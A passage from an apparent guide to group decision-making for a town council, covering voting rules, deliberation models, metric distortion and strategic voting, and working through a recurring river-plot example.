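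The evidence is weaker on cycles, which are the reason for wanting single-peaked preferences. List and colleagues confirmed by simulation that a score closer to 1 makes cycles less likely. But all 13 issues in these polls already had a Condorcet winner before the discussion, so the polls can't show whether discussion would produce one where none existed. Discussion did change which option was the Condorcet winner in eight cases. If people in the town have been arguing about the river plot for years, the issue resembles the Australian head of state more than revenue sharing in New Haven, and the council should not count on much improvement.

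### When discussion creates a cycle

Rad and Roy (2021), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, simulated group discussions on a computer. Discussion generally moved the groups towards a version of the single-peaked pattern that allows for ties. But when members were strongly biased towards their own opinions, discussion tended to create inconsistent group preferences rather than remove them.

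In the model, members take turns announcing their rankings of three options. After each announcement, every listener moves to the ranking that best balances closeness to the speaker's ranking against closeness to her own. A small case without ties shows how this can go wrong. Ana ranks the park first, then the flats, then the car park. Ben ranks the flats first, then the car park, then the park. Cleo ranks the park first, then the car park, then the flats. A majority prefers the park to each of the other options, so there is no cycle.

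Ben speaks first. Each listener gives his ranking a weight of 0.2 and her own 0.8, and chooses the new ranking that minimises

0.2 × (distance from Ben)² + 0.8 × (distance from her old ranking)²

where distance is the number of pairs of options on which two rankings differ. Cleo differs from Ben on all three pairs. If she stays where she is, the sum is 0.2 × 9 = 1.8, and if she changes one pair, it is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.6. She therefore changes one, and may do it by putting the car park above the park. Ana differs from Ben on two pairs. Staying gives her 0.8 and changing one pair gives her 1.0, so she stays.

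The three members now have exactly the rankings that produce the voting cycle. More discussion won't end it, because each member disagrees with each of the others on two pairs and nobody will move again. If they had given speakers the same weight as themselves, Ana would have moved as well.

The model is crude because everyone starts with a random ranking and nobody gives a reason. Sahrani (2025), in *Modelling Meta-Agreement through Deliberation*, repeated part of the work and objected that it leaves out meta-agreement, since the members never discuss what the options are like. In Sahrani's own model they do, and cycles become rarer. The simulations therefore give a convener a reason to worry about stubborn panels, but they are not a forecast of how a real panel will behave.

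Single-peaked rankings don't prove that a discussion was fair either. Rad, Braun and Roy, in *Anchoring as a Structural Bias of Deliberation*, used the same kind of model to measure the advantage of speaking first. In groups of 26 or more, the group's final ranking was closest to the first speaker's original ranking, counting ties, in 35 to 37 per cent of runs. For members who neither spoke first nor had the most influence, the figure was about 8 per cent. Groups in which the first speaker had this advantage often also moved further towards single-peaked rankings, so some of that movement may come from members following the first speaker. If the council collects private rankings before the discussion, it can at least check whether the group's final ranking is close to the first speaker's original one.

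### When the reasons and the conclusion disagree

Panels often have to judge several connected questions. Suppose the river panel agrees that the town should build a flood wall if and only if the plot is likely to flood again and a wall would keep the water out of the cellars.

| Member | Will it flood again? | Would a wall work? | Build the wall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
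| Cleo | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member is consistent, but the majority accepts both reasons for the wall and rejects the wall, a problem known as the discursive dilemma. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved a general version. Any procedure that works for every combination of consistent individual judgements, treats all members equally and decides every question by the same method will sometimes give the group incomplete or inconsistent answers. The result resembles Arrow's theorem but applies to judgements instead of rankings.

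The panel can avoid this contradiction in two common ways. It can vote on the premises, here the first two questions, and let the conclusion follow from them, which leads it to build the wall. Or it can vote only on the conclusion, which leads it not to build. Both give up the requirement to decide every question by the same method.

Deciding by premises gives the panel reasons that it can publish and apply again. If residents of another street ask for a wall next year, the panel has already taken a position on whether walls work. But the outcome may have little support. For example, the panel might add a third premise, that the town can afford the wall. If Ana rejects only the first premise, Ben only the second and Cleo only the third, every premise passes by two to one, and the panel builds a wall that none of its members wants.

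Deciding by the conclusion prevents this, but the panel can't explain its decision. It could publish three separate opinions, as some courts do, but the council still wouldn't know whether to plan for another flood.

The choice between the two methods depends on which mistake would be worse. Suppose 21 members judge each of the two original premises independently, and each judgment has a two-in-three chance of being right. If both premises are true, the majority gets both right nearly nine times in ten. A single member gets both right only four times in nine, so a direct vote approves the wall only about three times in ten. A larger panel voting directly would approve it even less often. If just one premise is true, deciding by premises approves a useless wall about 5 per cent of the time, while a direct vote almost never does. The panel should therefore decide by premises when missing a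 needed flood wall would be much worse than building an unnecessary one.

This assumes the members agree on which premises matter. A chair who draws up the list can make the conclusion harder to reach by adding a doubtful premise. If Ben would build the wall for a different reason, such as to carry a footpath, a vote on the two premises leaves his reason out.

### Packages and minorities

Many panels, like Snohomish County's assembly, produce a set of recommendations. Suppose the plot becomes a park and the council will pay for five features. Sixty members approve of the same five sports facilities, and the other 40 approve of five features for wildlife. If the council picks the five features with the most approvals, it picks only sports facilities, and 40 per cent of the panel gets nothing it asked for.

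Each decision follows the majority, but the same people lose every time, as they do with a list of the most popular statements. A proportional rule corrects this by taking into account what each member has already won.

Proportional approval voting does this with the declining scores (1, ½, ⅓ and so on) that Halpern and colleagues used for such lists. Five sports facilities score 60 × (1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + ⅕) = 137. Three sports facilities and two wildlife features score 60 × (1 + ½ + ⅓) + 40 × (1 + ½) = 170, which is the highest possible total.

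The method of equal shares gives the same result and is easier to explain. Each of the 100 members gets five tokens, and every feature costs 100. Supporters of a feature split its cost as evenly as their remaining tokens allow. The sports supporters have 300 tokens in total, enough for three facilities, and the wildlife supporters have 200, enough for two. If no group has enough tokens left to buy another feature, a second rule has to fill any remaining places.

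A proportional rule doesn't protect every minority. A group of 15 members has only 75 tokens and can't buy anything by itself. Forty members may also get nothing if their wishes are scattered over many features, because the rule protects people who want the same thing. Under the 80 per cent supermajority threshold used in Snohomish County, neither the sports facilities nor the wildlife features would pass, so the minority could block the majority's proposals but couldn't get any of its own.

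Proportional rules also assume the items can be judged separately. Suppose Ana wants a playground and a café, Ben a playground and a pond, and Cleo a café and a pond, and all three think building everything would leave no grass. Each item passes by two to one, and the panel gets the combination everybody likes least. Voting on whole packages would avoid this, but ten yes-or-no items make 1,024 packages, so the council would first have to group the items that affect one another.

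### Can discussion protect a minority by itself?

If discussion makes the majority more sympathetic to the minority's proposals, an ordinary approval vote might be enough. Mehra, Sreenivas and Larson tested this in 10,000 simulations (*Deliberation and Voting in Approval-Based Multi-Winner Elections*, 2023). In each, 80 majority and 20 minority voters chose five winners from 50 options by approving about ten each. Before voting, they took turns revealing how much they liked each option. Listeners moved towards a speaker's rating if it was close enough to their own, and gave at least as much weight to speakers from their own side as to others.

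The next table shows how many of the five winners under approval voting the minority had favoured more than the majority did before the discussion. The minority makes up a fifth of the voters, so its proportional share would be one winner.

| Discussion | Minority-supported winners, on average |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Separate groups for majority and minority | 0.20 |
| Random groups | 0.30 |
| Groups that mirror the whole population | 0.48 |
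| Random groups, reshuffled over five rounds | 0.65 |
| One group of 100 | 0.92 |

Mixing people helped, and so did having them meet new people in each round. Random reshuffling did as well as a more complex method that minimised repeat meetings (0.66), so a convener can use random reshuffling.

Mehra and colleagues conclude that a simple rule with good discussion can match a sophisticated one. Their evidence is a score combining voters' total satisfaction with the number of voters who approved at least one of the winning options. Approval voting, the simple rule, scored 0.84 without discussion and 0.95 after one round in mixed groups. Proportional approval voting, the sophisticated rule, scored 0.92 without discussion. But a council choosing between the two rules would hold the discussion either way, so it would need to compare their scores after discussion.

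Some formal guarantees also proved weak in the simulations. Before any discussion, approval voting met the stronger version of justified representation in 99.5 per cent of runs but elected none of the options the minority had favoured. A minority voter who approved ten options may well have included one of the majority's favourites, and one such voter is enough to meet the standard for the whole minority.

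The simulated voters were honest, and the model made them move towards views close enough to their own. Even under these assumptions, one round of discussion in mixed groups gave the minority only about half its share. Real majorities may be less willing to move. If the council wants to be sure that 20 members out of 100 can win one place in five, it should use a proportional rule and treat any sympathy from the discussion as a bonus.

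### Matching the rule to the task

| Task | Example | Rule to start with | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose one option | Park, flats or car park | Copeland, with Borda to break ties | Ignores how strongly members feel |
| Choose a number on a scale | Height of the flood wall | Median | Ignores how far the others are from it |
| Choose a set of recommendations | Five features for the park | Equal shares or proportional approval voting | Needs items that don't depend on one another |
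| Make linked judgements | Flood risk, whether a wall works, whether to build it | Vote on the premises | Can produce a conclusion that most members reject |

For a single choice, Copeland picks the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. Plurality is defensible when there are only two options, because all four rules then agree. If members have many options and only enough time to mark the acceptable ones, approval voting is a reasonable substitute. Unlike quadratic voting, none of these rules lets members show that one question matters more to them than another.

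When a group is choosing a number, single-peaked preferences are a natural assumption, since someone who wants a wall two metres high will usually prefer 1.8 metres to 1.2. The median of the members' preferred heights then beats every other height in a majority vote. Members also have little reason to exaggerate their preferences when the group uses the median, but they have more reason to when it uses the average.

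When a group divides a fixed budget, taking the median for each item can leave money unspent. Suppose Ana wants to spend everything on trees, Ben everything on play equipment and Cleo everything on benches. The median for each item is zero, so nothing is spent, while the average gives each item a third of the budget. Lorenz and Neumann cite a proof that weighted averaging is the only method of dividing money among several projects that treats the projects alike and gives nothing to a project when every member gives it nothing. They add that public bodies rarely use weighted averaging.

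When judgements are linked, the panel can vote on the conclusion as well as the premises and publish both results. If the results conflict, the members know which premise to revisit before they decide. This works only if the council has said beforehand which vote will count. Otherwise, the members will argue for whichever suits them.

Bachmann and colleagues propose a similar matching for AI development, linking separate decisions to multi-winner voting, the division of a fixed amount, and votes that aim at a correct answer. One process can contain several such tasks. The river panel might first judge the flood risk, then choose a use for the plot, then set the height of the wall and pick the features, using a different rule each time. The council should announce all of these rules before it collects any rankings, because anyone who has already seen the 100 members' rankings can get the park,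 the flats or the car park by proposing a defensible rule that selects it.

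## Using small groups to improve a large group's choice

A voting rule that uses rankings gives a slight preference the same weight as a strong one. Ana, whose cellar floods, has the same say as a neighbour who would hardly notice the difference. Quadratic voting recovers some information about how strongly people feel by making them spend tokens on votes. Another approach is to have people express this in conversation. Small random groups discuss the options, each group makes a choice, and a voting rule then combines the groups' choices instead of individual votes.

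### What a ranking can cost

Suppose the park (A) and the flats (B) are two units apart on a line, and each of 100 residents is at the point that represents what they want. A resident's dissatisfaction is their distance from the option the town chooses. If 51 residents are just on the park's side of the midpoint and 49 are at the flats, the park wins the vote. Dissatisfaction is then about 1 for each resident in the first group and 2 for each in the second, a total of about 149. If the town had chosen the flats, it would have been about 1 for each resident in the first group and zero for the second, a total of about 51. The winning option therefore produces nearly three times as much total dissatisfaction as the losing one.

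The distortion of a voting rule is the worst such ratio it can produce, over all possible rankings and all positions of people and options that fit them. A rule with a distortion of 1 would always choose the option with the smallest total distance to the people. The positions don't have to lie on a line, but the distances must obey the triangle inequality, which means that going through a third point is never shorter than going directly.

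With two options, the majority winner's total distance from the voters is at most three times the other option's. The park and the flats are 2 units apart. If the park wins, each supporter of the flats can be paired with a different supporter of the park. The park's supporter is at least 1 unit from the flats, so the pair's total distance from the flats is at least 1. Their total distance from the park is at most 2 more than their total distance from the flats, which makes it at most three times as large. Any park supporters left over only lower the ratio.

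No deterministic rule, meaning one that always gives the same answer to the same rankings, can guarantee a choice less than 3 times as bad for the voters overall as the best option. *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (Cai, Frank and colleagues, 2026) shows why with just two voters who disagree. The rule has to side with one of them, and that voter may be almost indifferent while the other cares as much as possible. The chosen option is then 3 times as bad as the other. A coin toss would reduce this to 2 times on average. More complicated examples show that no randomised rule can guarantee less than about 2.11, and Cai and colleagues found one that guarantees 2.1248.

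The Copeland rule, which picks the option that beats the most rivals, guarantees only a distortion of at most 5. A newer deterministic rule, Plurality Veto, lowers this bound to 3. Each option starts with one point for every first-choice vote, and voters take turns removing a point from their least favourite option that still has any.

A guarantee also depends on how much information about the votes the rule uses. *Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules* (2026) puts the best guarantee for a randomised rule at 4 if it uses only the winner of each pairwise vote, and at 3 if it also uses the margins. All these figures describe the worst case, so they don't predict how well a rule will do on an ordinary question.

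### Groups of three

Suppose three of the 100 residents, drawn at random, pick whichever option has the lower total cost for the three of them. If two come from the middle and one from the flats, the total cost is 4 for the park and 2 for the flats, so they choose the flats. They choose the park only if all three come from the middle, which happens about 13 per cent of the time. The other 87 per cent of groups choose the flats, which have the lower total cost for the town.

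Even a small panel would usually get this case right. If 18 people from a large town with the same division of opinion formed six groups of three, at least four of the groups would choose the flats about 97 per cent of the time.

Goel, Goyal and Munagala (2025), in *Metric Distortion of Small-group Deliberation*, turned this idea into a complete procedure:

1. Take two of the options.
2. Draw many random groups of the same size, and ask each to discuss those two options and choose one.
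3. Record which option more groups chose.
4. Do the same for every other pair of options.
5. Apply the Copeland rule to the results.

They modelled a group's choice in two ways, both based on each member's lean. A member's lean is the difference between their distances to the two options, divided by the distance between the options. It runs from 0 for someone who is indifferent to 1 for someone who cares as much as possible. In the averaging model, the side with the larger total lean always wins. In the random choice model, each side wins with a probability proportional to its total lean. Suppose Ana leans towards the park by 0.8, while Ben and Cleo lean towards the flats by 0.3 each. The totals are 0.8 for the park and 0.6 for the flats, so the park is certain to win in the averaging model and has a 57 per cent chance in the random choice model.

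| Group size | Guarantee, averaging model | Guarantee, random choice model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.41 | 3.35 |
| 3 | 2.78 | 2.31 |
| 4 | Not calculated | 1.91 |

The figure of 2.78 comes from asking how badly groups of three can choose. Suppose half the town stands at the flats and the other half a quarter of the way from the park to the flats. The first half lean towards the flats by 1, and the second half lean towards the park by ½, so two people from the second half balance one from the first. If such ties go to the park, it wins every group with at least two members from the second half, which is half of all groups. Yet the town's total distance to the park is 5/3 of its total distance to the flats.

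With two options, this is very nearly the worst case, so groups of three cut the distortion from 3 to about 1.67. With more options, the Copeland winner may beat the best option only indirectly, by beating another option that beats the best one. The error can then occur twice, so the bound on distortion is 1.67 squared, or about 2.78.

Goel and colleagues compare the averaging model with deterministic rules, which can't guarantee less than 3, and the random choice model with randomised rules, which can't guarantee less than 2.11. Groups of three in the random choice model beat the best randomised rule known at the time, but they don't beat Cai and colleagues' later rule, which guarantees 2.1248 from rankings alone. Groups of four still do better than any randomised rule could without discussion.

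In both models, the guarantee approaches 1 as the groups grow, but the models leave out some problems with large groups. Goel and colleagues use many small groups instead of one large one because of the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people began to conform in groups of about five.

### Why pairs guarantee less

Two people with equally strong and opposite preferences reach a deadlock. Suppose 71 per cent of residents stand at the flats and 29 per cent at the park, and every deadlocked pair defaults to the park. Only about half of random pairs consist of two supporters of the flats, so the park can tie with the flats on 29 per cent support. Yet the residents' total distance from the park is 2.4 times their total distance from the flats. In groups of three, one side always outnumbers the other, and the park would win only about a fifth of the groups.

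A third option can make this worse. Suppose the council has settled on flats, and residents must choose between one, two and three storeys. 71 per cent want two storeys and 29 per cent want three. Half of all pairs contain two people who want two storeys. These pairs are indifferent between one and three, so one storey can draw with three if it wins all their ties. Three storeys can draw with two if it wins whenever a pair disagrees. If a draw counts as a win, one storey beats three and three beats two, so a rule that accepts indirect wins may choose one storey. Nobody wants one storey, and the total gap between the height residents want and the height they get is 4.41 times as large as it would be with two. It is unlikely that every tie would fall the wrong way in practice, but a guarantee has to allow for it.

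Pairs do better if the organisers choose who meets whom. In *Deliberation via Matching*, Munagala, Ye and Zhang (2025) proposed pairing people who disagree about two options until one side runs out. Each pair's choice then counts alongside the individual votes. In the example with 51 and 49 residents, this makes 49 pairs, each with one person from the middle and one from the flats. All 49 pairs choose the flats, which win by 98 to 51.

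With two options, this method guarantees 2, and no deterministic rule that uses pairs can do better. Suppose two people prefer the park, one prefers the flats, and both mixed pairs choose the flats. The park's supporters may be almost indifferent, in which case the flats are the better choice. Or they may care as much as the third person does, in which case the park is better and the pairs chose the flats only to settle a deadlock. The pairs' choices are the same in both cases, so a deterministic rule must pick the same option in both.

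With more options, replacing Copeland's rule with a more elaborate one gives a guarantee of 3. This is no better than what Plurality Veto achieves without any discussion, but the discussion method requires much less of each person. In a large enough town, nearly everyone would compare at most two options and have at most one conversation.

### Two options at a time

Letting each group choose freely from the whole list can lead to a decision that costs nearly three times as much as the best option. Suppose a town of 1,000 can build a riverside park that would cost each resident 1.01. The list also includes a pet project for every possible group of three, which would cost its three members 1 each and everyone else 3 each. All three members of each group slightly prefer their own project to the park, so they name it. No group names the park, so a rule that combines the groups' favourites has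 to choose a pet project. Its total cost is 2,994, against 1,010 for the park. In a larger town the ratio gets closer to 3, and using groups of four or five makes hardly any difference.

If the groups compare only two options at a time, the park beats each pet project, since almost no group includes anyone who would benefit from that project. Groups could also rank the whole list. Goel and colleagues show that the guarantee of 2.78 then still holds in the averaging model, because the rule can use the park's second place in almost every ranking. Reporting only a favourite causes the harm, so a council should not ask each table for its single best proposal and count the answers.

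Comparing pairs takes too long when there are many options, but three options make only three pairs. If the river panel spent ten minutes on each pair, it could finish in half an hour.

### One draft passed from pair to pair

Sometimes the panel has no list of options to start from, for example when it has to write a policy or divide a budget. *Sequential Deliberation for Social Choice* (Fain, Goel and colleagues, 2017) proposes a procedure for such cases. One person's favourite outcome becomes the first draft. Two randomly chosen people then try to agree on something better. If they succeed, their version replaces the draft; otherwise, the draft stands. Another random pair then repeats the process, and so on.

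Fain and colleagues assume that each pair chooses the outcome that maximises the product of the two members' gains over the draft, a standard model called Nash bargaining. When the options lie on a line, the pair always chooses the median of the draft and the two members' favourites. Suppose the draft is a flood wall one metre high, Ana wants 1.5 metres and Ben wants 2.5. Both want a higher wall, so they agree on 1.5, which becomes the new draft. If the next two people want 1.2 and 2 metres, any change would make one of them worse off, so the draft stays at 1.5.

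On a line, or in similar spaces such as trees and grids, the worst-case expected distortion of sequential deliberation falls towards 1.208. It drops below 1.22 within nine rounds, which need at most 20 people, however large the town is. No method that must choose somebody's favourite can guarantee a distortion below 2 in these spaces. In spaces of any shape, sequential deliberation guarantees only that the distortion is at most 3.

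The remaining error arises because a minority sometimes gets its way by chance. Suppose 71 per cent of people want a one-metre wall and 29 per cent want two metres. The draft changes only when both members of a pair want the other height, so it is at two metres about 15 per cent of the time. The average gap between the draft height and the height each person wants is 2.4 times as large at two metres as at one. Averaged over time, the gap is therefore about 1.21 times the lowest possible.

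### Attachment to the current draft

People who revise a draft may also be reluctant to change it much. Tu and Goel (2026), in *Anchored Sequential Deliberation*, give the example of students revising a lab rule that their professor drafted. Large edits take effort and can seem confrontational, so the students suggest small ones.

In the model, each person moves part of the way towards the draft before the bargaining starts. The anchoring strength λ (lambda) is the fraction of the distance they move, and the result of each round is

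new draft = (1 − λ) × median + λ × old draft

where the median is the one that people would have reached without anchoring. When Ana and Ben revise the one-metre draft with an anchoring strength of 0.8, they raise the wall to 1.1 metres instead of 1.5.

Anchoring makes the process slower but the result more stable. As a panel holds more rounds, the first draft matters less and the possible outcomes approach a long-run distribution. The second column of the table uses Tu and Goel's formula to give a number of rounds guaranteed to bring the outcomes within 0.01 of that distribution when the range of options has length 1. The third column gives the long-run distortion when opinions are spread evenly over the range.

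| Anchoring strength | Rounds that suffice | Long-run distortion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 1.14 |
| 0.5 | 17 | 1.04 to 1.06 |
| 0.8 | 44 | 1.01 to 1.02 |

The numbers of rounds are upper bounds, and some populations need fewer. At a strength of 0.8, however, Tu and Goel's lower bound is 18 rounds for every population. At ten minutes a round, 18 rounds would take three hours and 44 would take more than seven.

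A panel that stops early leaves a lot of power with whoever wrote the first draft. If two panels start from drafts at opposite ends of the range and the anchoring strength is 0.8, their drafts will still be at least 40 per cent of the range apart on average after four rounds. A council that expects people to defer to its draft should either allow many more rounds or start several panels from different drafts and compare the results.

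Stronger anchoring makes the result steadier but not always better. In the town where 71 per cent want a one-metre wall and 29 per cent want two metres, a panel without anchoring ends with two metres about 15 per cent of the time and one metre otherwise. With very strong anchoring, it ends close to 1.15 metres nearly every time. In both cases, the average gap between the wall's height and the height each resident wants is about 1.21 times what it would be with a one-metre wall. This ratio is the worst case at every anchoring strength. Stronger anchoring never widens the long-run average gap, but it narrows the gap substantially only when opinions are spread fairly evenly around the middle.

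Tu and Goel's results apply only to choices along a single line, such as the height of a wall, and assume that everyone is equally attached to the draft. If Ana ignored the draft while everyone else deferred to it, she would probably have more influence than the others.

### What the models assume

The averaging model assumes that people honestly show how much they care. In the example with 51 and 49 residents, suppose all 51 people in the middle talk as if the flats would be a disaster for them. A group of three then chooses the park whenever at least two of its members come from the middle, which happens just over half the time. The park therefore wins again, and the groups no longer improve the choice.

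People may also understate strong feelings. Goel and colleagues tested a version of the random choice model in which influence rises with the square root of a person's lean, so someone who cares four times as much has only twice the influence. This weakens the guarantee for groups of three from 2.31 to 2.98. As groups grow, the guarantee improves toward 2 instead of 1.

Sequential deliberation depends less on the intensity of preferences. On a line, the median depends only on the two favourites and the draft, so exaggerating how much one cares doesn't change the result. Fain and colleagues also prove that if everyone else reports their favourite honestly, nobody gains by misreporting their own. The proof covers the same spaces as the 1.208 bound, and it assumes that the platform calculates the median from the reports, because two people who negotiate face to face can still bluff.

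A second assumption is that nobody dominates for reasons unrelated to how much they care. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that their models leave out two things: some people are more persuasive than others, and some follow their party's lead. If one confident person decides for each group, and confidence is unrelated to opinion, 51 per cent of the groups choose the park, just as in a plain vote. If confident people tend to be on the same side, the groups do worse than the vote. Speaking time and authority were unequal even in the gender experiment's groups of five, so making groups small doesn't remove this problem.

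The third assumption, that costs are comparable across people, is probably the hardest to defend. The group has to add the cost of Ana's flooded cellar to the cost of Ben's longer walk from the car. The triangle inequality also puts the same limit on how much each person can have at stake, because nobody's costs for two options can differ by more than the distance between the options.

Real stakes can differ far more. Suppose one resident in 20 lives on a street that floods, and a car park would harm each of them by 100 units and benefit each of the others by 1. Per 100 residents, the car park does 500 units of harm and 95 of good. But only 14 per cent of random groups of three include a resident from those streets. Even if these residents always persuade their groups, the other 86 per cent choose the car park. The guarantees don't cover this case, and Cai and colleagues note that without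 the triangle inequality, distortion has no general limit. The council would have to place someone from those streets in more of the groups, or give the flooded households a separate vote.

Munagala and colleagues assume that a conversation reveals how strongly people feel without changing what they want. Deliberative Polls show that discussion often does change people's minds. Such changes may improve the choice, but the calculations don't account for them.

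### Evidence from real groups

The guarantees come from mathematical proofs, and Tu and Goel add computer simulations. The evidence on whether real groups behave like the models is mostly indirect.

Some evidence fits the bargaining model in sequential deliberation better than the averaging model. *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) reports experiments in which people judged which proposal was the best compromise. Suppose one proposal gives three people gains of 8, 1 and 1, and another gives each of them 3. The first has the higher total (10 against 9), but the second has the higher product (27 against 8). When totals and products favoured different proposals, participants overwhelmingly chose the one with the higher product. But they were judging scenarios, and people who have to live with the result may choose differently.

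*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) provides weak evidence in the other direction. Groups of language models judged moral dilemmas more by total consequences than single models did, and the paper cites a similar pattern in people when no moral norm is at stake. However, moral dilemmas are very different from a dispute over a river plot.

The AmericaSpeaks meetings on the federal budget come closer to real use, and their randomly assigned tables influenced participants' views. But the researchers measured individual opinions and did not test the averaging model's prediction that a table settles on the option with the smallest total distance from its members' views.

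A direct test would need to measure privately, before anyone speaks, how strongly residents feel about the options. The council could ask each resident how many hours they would give to get their preferred option, which is crude but fairer to poorer residents than asking about money. It could then randomly assign residents to an ordinary vote, to groups of three or to pairs of people who disagree, and compare residents' total dissatisfaction with the options chosen. It should also record who spoke most in each group. If the groups' choices follow the most talkative members more closely than the private answers, the small groups are not working as the models assume.

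## Guarding against strategic voting, strategic talk and fake participants

The formulas for small groups assume that people show honestly how much they care. Many will, but if a decision is worth influencing, some won't. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) sorts manipulation by its target: who counts, what they value, or how a process combines their values. People can manipulate any of these while designing the process or once it is running. The paper is about AI systems that would take their ethics from society as a whole, but most of its examples come from ordinary politics.

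| Target | While designing the process | Once the process is running |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts | Admit only allies | Tell rivals the wrong day to vote |
| What they value | Ask loaded questions | Spread false information, or misreport one's own preferences |
| How to combine their values | Draw electoral districts that favour one side | None listed, since Baum treats tampering with the count as a change of design |

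Baum's definition of manipulation covers any action that shifts the result in the actor's favour, including teaching ethics and campaigning for women's suffrage. Society therefore needs a standard for telling good manipulation from bad. Baum argues that this standard can't come from the vote itself, because manipulation affects who votes and what they want. A convener can mostly avoid this problem by counting only deception and false identities as manipulation, and not persuasion with good reasons, which is the purpose of deliberation.

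### When a false ballot pays

Misreporting can be very simple. When the 100 members of the enlarged river panel vote honestly in a runoff, the flats (B) drop out with 25 first choices, and the car park (C) beats the park (A) by 60 to 40. Suppose 11 of the park's 40 supporters put the flats first instead. The flats now have 36 first choices, the car park 35 and the park 29, so the park drops out and the flats beat the car park by 65 to 35. By ranking their favourite lower, the 11 get their second choice instead of their last, and eight of them would have been enough to change the result.

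The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s that changing the rule can't remove this problem altogether. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem applies to every voting rule that meets four conditions:

1. Members may rank the options in any order.
2. The rule always picks exactly one winner, using only the rankings and no element of chance.
3. At least three options can win.
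4. No member is a dictator, whose favourite among those options always wins.

For any such rule, there is some set of honest rankings where a single member can get a result she prefers by submitting a false one. This happens in the runoff if seven of the park's 40 supporters come to like the flats best. The park then has 33 first choices, the flats 32 and the car park 35. The car park still wins if everyone is honest, but any one of the park's remaining supporters can make the flats win by falsely ranking them first.

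The theorem doesn't establish how often such chances arise, and they are rarer under some rules than others. With the 100 members' original rankings, no group of like-minded members can gain by voting falsely under Copeland's rule with Borda to break ties. If all 35 supporters of the car park put the flats last, for example, they create a cycle, and the park, their own last choice, wins the tie-break. Borda alone is easier to exploit. In the earlier example with 51 and 49 members, the flats win although the majority prefers the park. If the 51 falsely rank the car park above the flats, the park wins with 102 points, but the car park, which is nobody's first choice, gets 100 and the flats get 98.

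### Ways round the theorem

Each way of removing the incentive to vote strategically has a drawback. In a vote between only two options, for example, nobody has a reason to lie about their preference, but whoever picks the two options has a great deal of control over the agenda.

Single-peaked preferences remove the first condition. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo want a flood wall 1.2, 1.5 and 2.5 metres high, and the panel builds to the median, 1.5. Cleo can't raise it by asking for five metres, because Ben's 1.5 would still be the median. She can move it only by asking for less than 1.5, which takes it further from what she wants. If the panel used the average, she could ask for 4.8 metres and get exactly 2.5. The median works only for choices along a line, and it ignores how much anyone cares. It also fails if someone's preferences have two peaks. For example, Ben may have a reason to misreport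 if he would rather have no wall than a low one that spoils the view without keeping the water out.

Chance removes the second condition. The council could draw one ballot at random and adopt its first choice. Nobody would have a reason to lie, since a ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then its first choice wins. But the flats, which beat both rivals head to head, would win only 25 per cent of the time, and a second draw would pick a different option about two times in three. Gibbard proved in 1977 that if a rule for three or more options uses only rankings, gives nobody a reason to lie and never picks an option that everyone likes less than another, it amounts to drawing a ballot at random, though some ballots may have a better chance than others.

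The theorem still holds when voters have limited information, but a false ballot becomes risky. The 11 park supporters have to guess how everyone else will vote. Suppose 16 of the 25 supporters of the flats rank the park second. The park would then win an honest runoff by 56 to 44. By voting falsely, the 11 would eliminate the park and lose the result they wanted most. But in a good discussion, members also learn what the others prefer, which reduces this risk. If the council hides preferences to prevent false ballots, it limits what members can learn from one another, and a faction that has quietly counted its supporters will still know more than everyone else.

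### The jury that votes without talking

People can also mislead one another before they vote. Most theory about this uses juries, because a jury makes a simple choice that can be clearly wrong.

Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, asked whether requiring a unanimous verdict protects innocent defendants. Suppose a defendant is equally likely to be guilty or innocent, and 12 jurors vote without talking to each other. Each juror has one private piece of evidence, which is right 70 per cent of the time, and wants to convict if guilt is more likely than innocence.

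Under unanimity, a juror's vote affects the verdict only if the other 11 all vote to convict. If they are voting on their evidence, a juror whose own evidence suggests innocence is outweighed 11 to 1, so she should vote to convict too. But if everyone reasoned this way, she would learn nothing from the other votes and would do better to trust her own evidence. In the model's solution, which lies between these two cases, jurors with evidence of innocence vote to convict 82 per cent of the time.

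| Rule and behaviour | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants acquitted |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, everyone votes on their own evidence | Under 0.001% | 98.6% |
| Unanimity, strategic jurors | 20.7% | 47.8% |
| Seven votes out of 12, everyone votes on their own evidence | 3.9% | 11.8% |

In the last row, jurors have no reason to vote against their evidence. Both kinds of mistake are therefore more common when jurors vote strategically under unanimity than under a bare majority. Adding jurors can make wrongful convictions more common. In this example, a jury of six would convict an innocent defendant 18.6 per cent of the time.

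*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) found that people often act as if they reason this way. Participants made decisions in groups of three or six, by majority or unanimity, with or without deliberating first. Under unanimity, a large fraction of participants voted for the equivalent of conviction although their own evidence pointed the other way. The model explained individuals' votes well but was less accurate about group decisions.

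### What talking changes

Real jurors talk, so they don't have to guess each other's evidence from votes. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 1997) added limited communication to the model, in effect a straw poll before the binding vote. If all the jurors would agree once they had seen all the evidence, nobody gains by hiding anything, so everyone can report and vote honestly. Coughlan concluded that unanimity then does better than any other rule.

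Jurors can also vote honestly without talking first if a split jury leads to a mistrial. A juror's vote then matters both when all the others want to convict and when they all want to acquit, so the juror can no longer infer guilt from the fact that the vote matters.

This defence of unanimity works only if jurors want the same thing. If they don't, and everyone knows it, Coughlan's model gives at least one of them a reason to lie under any voting rule. Austen-Smith and Feddersen (2005), in *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty and Voting Rules*, studied jurors who are unsure of one another's leanings. In their example, a cautious juror wants to convict only if all three jurors have evidence of guilt, while a keen juror wants to convict if at least one of them does. In one case, a keen juror has evidence that suggests innocence and expects the other two to report theirs honestly.

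- **Under unanimity**, her report can change the verdict in her favour only if both others have evidence of guilt and at least one of them is cautious. She wants a conviction in that case, so she gains by lying. Lying never costs her anything, because if she turns out to want an acquittal she can still veto the conviction.
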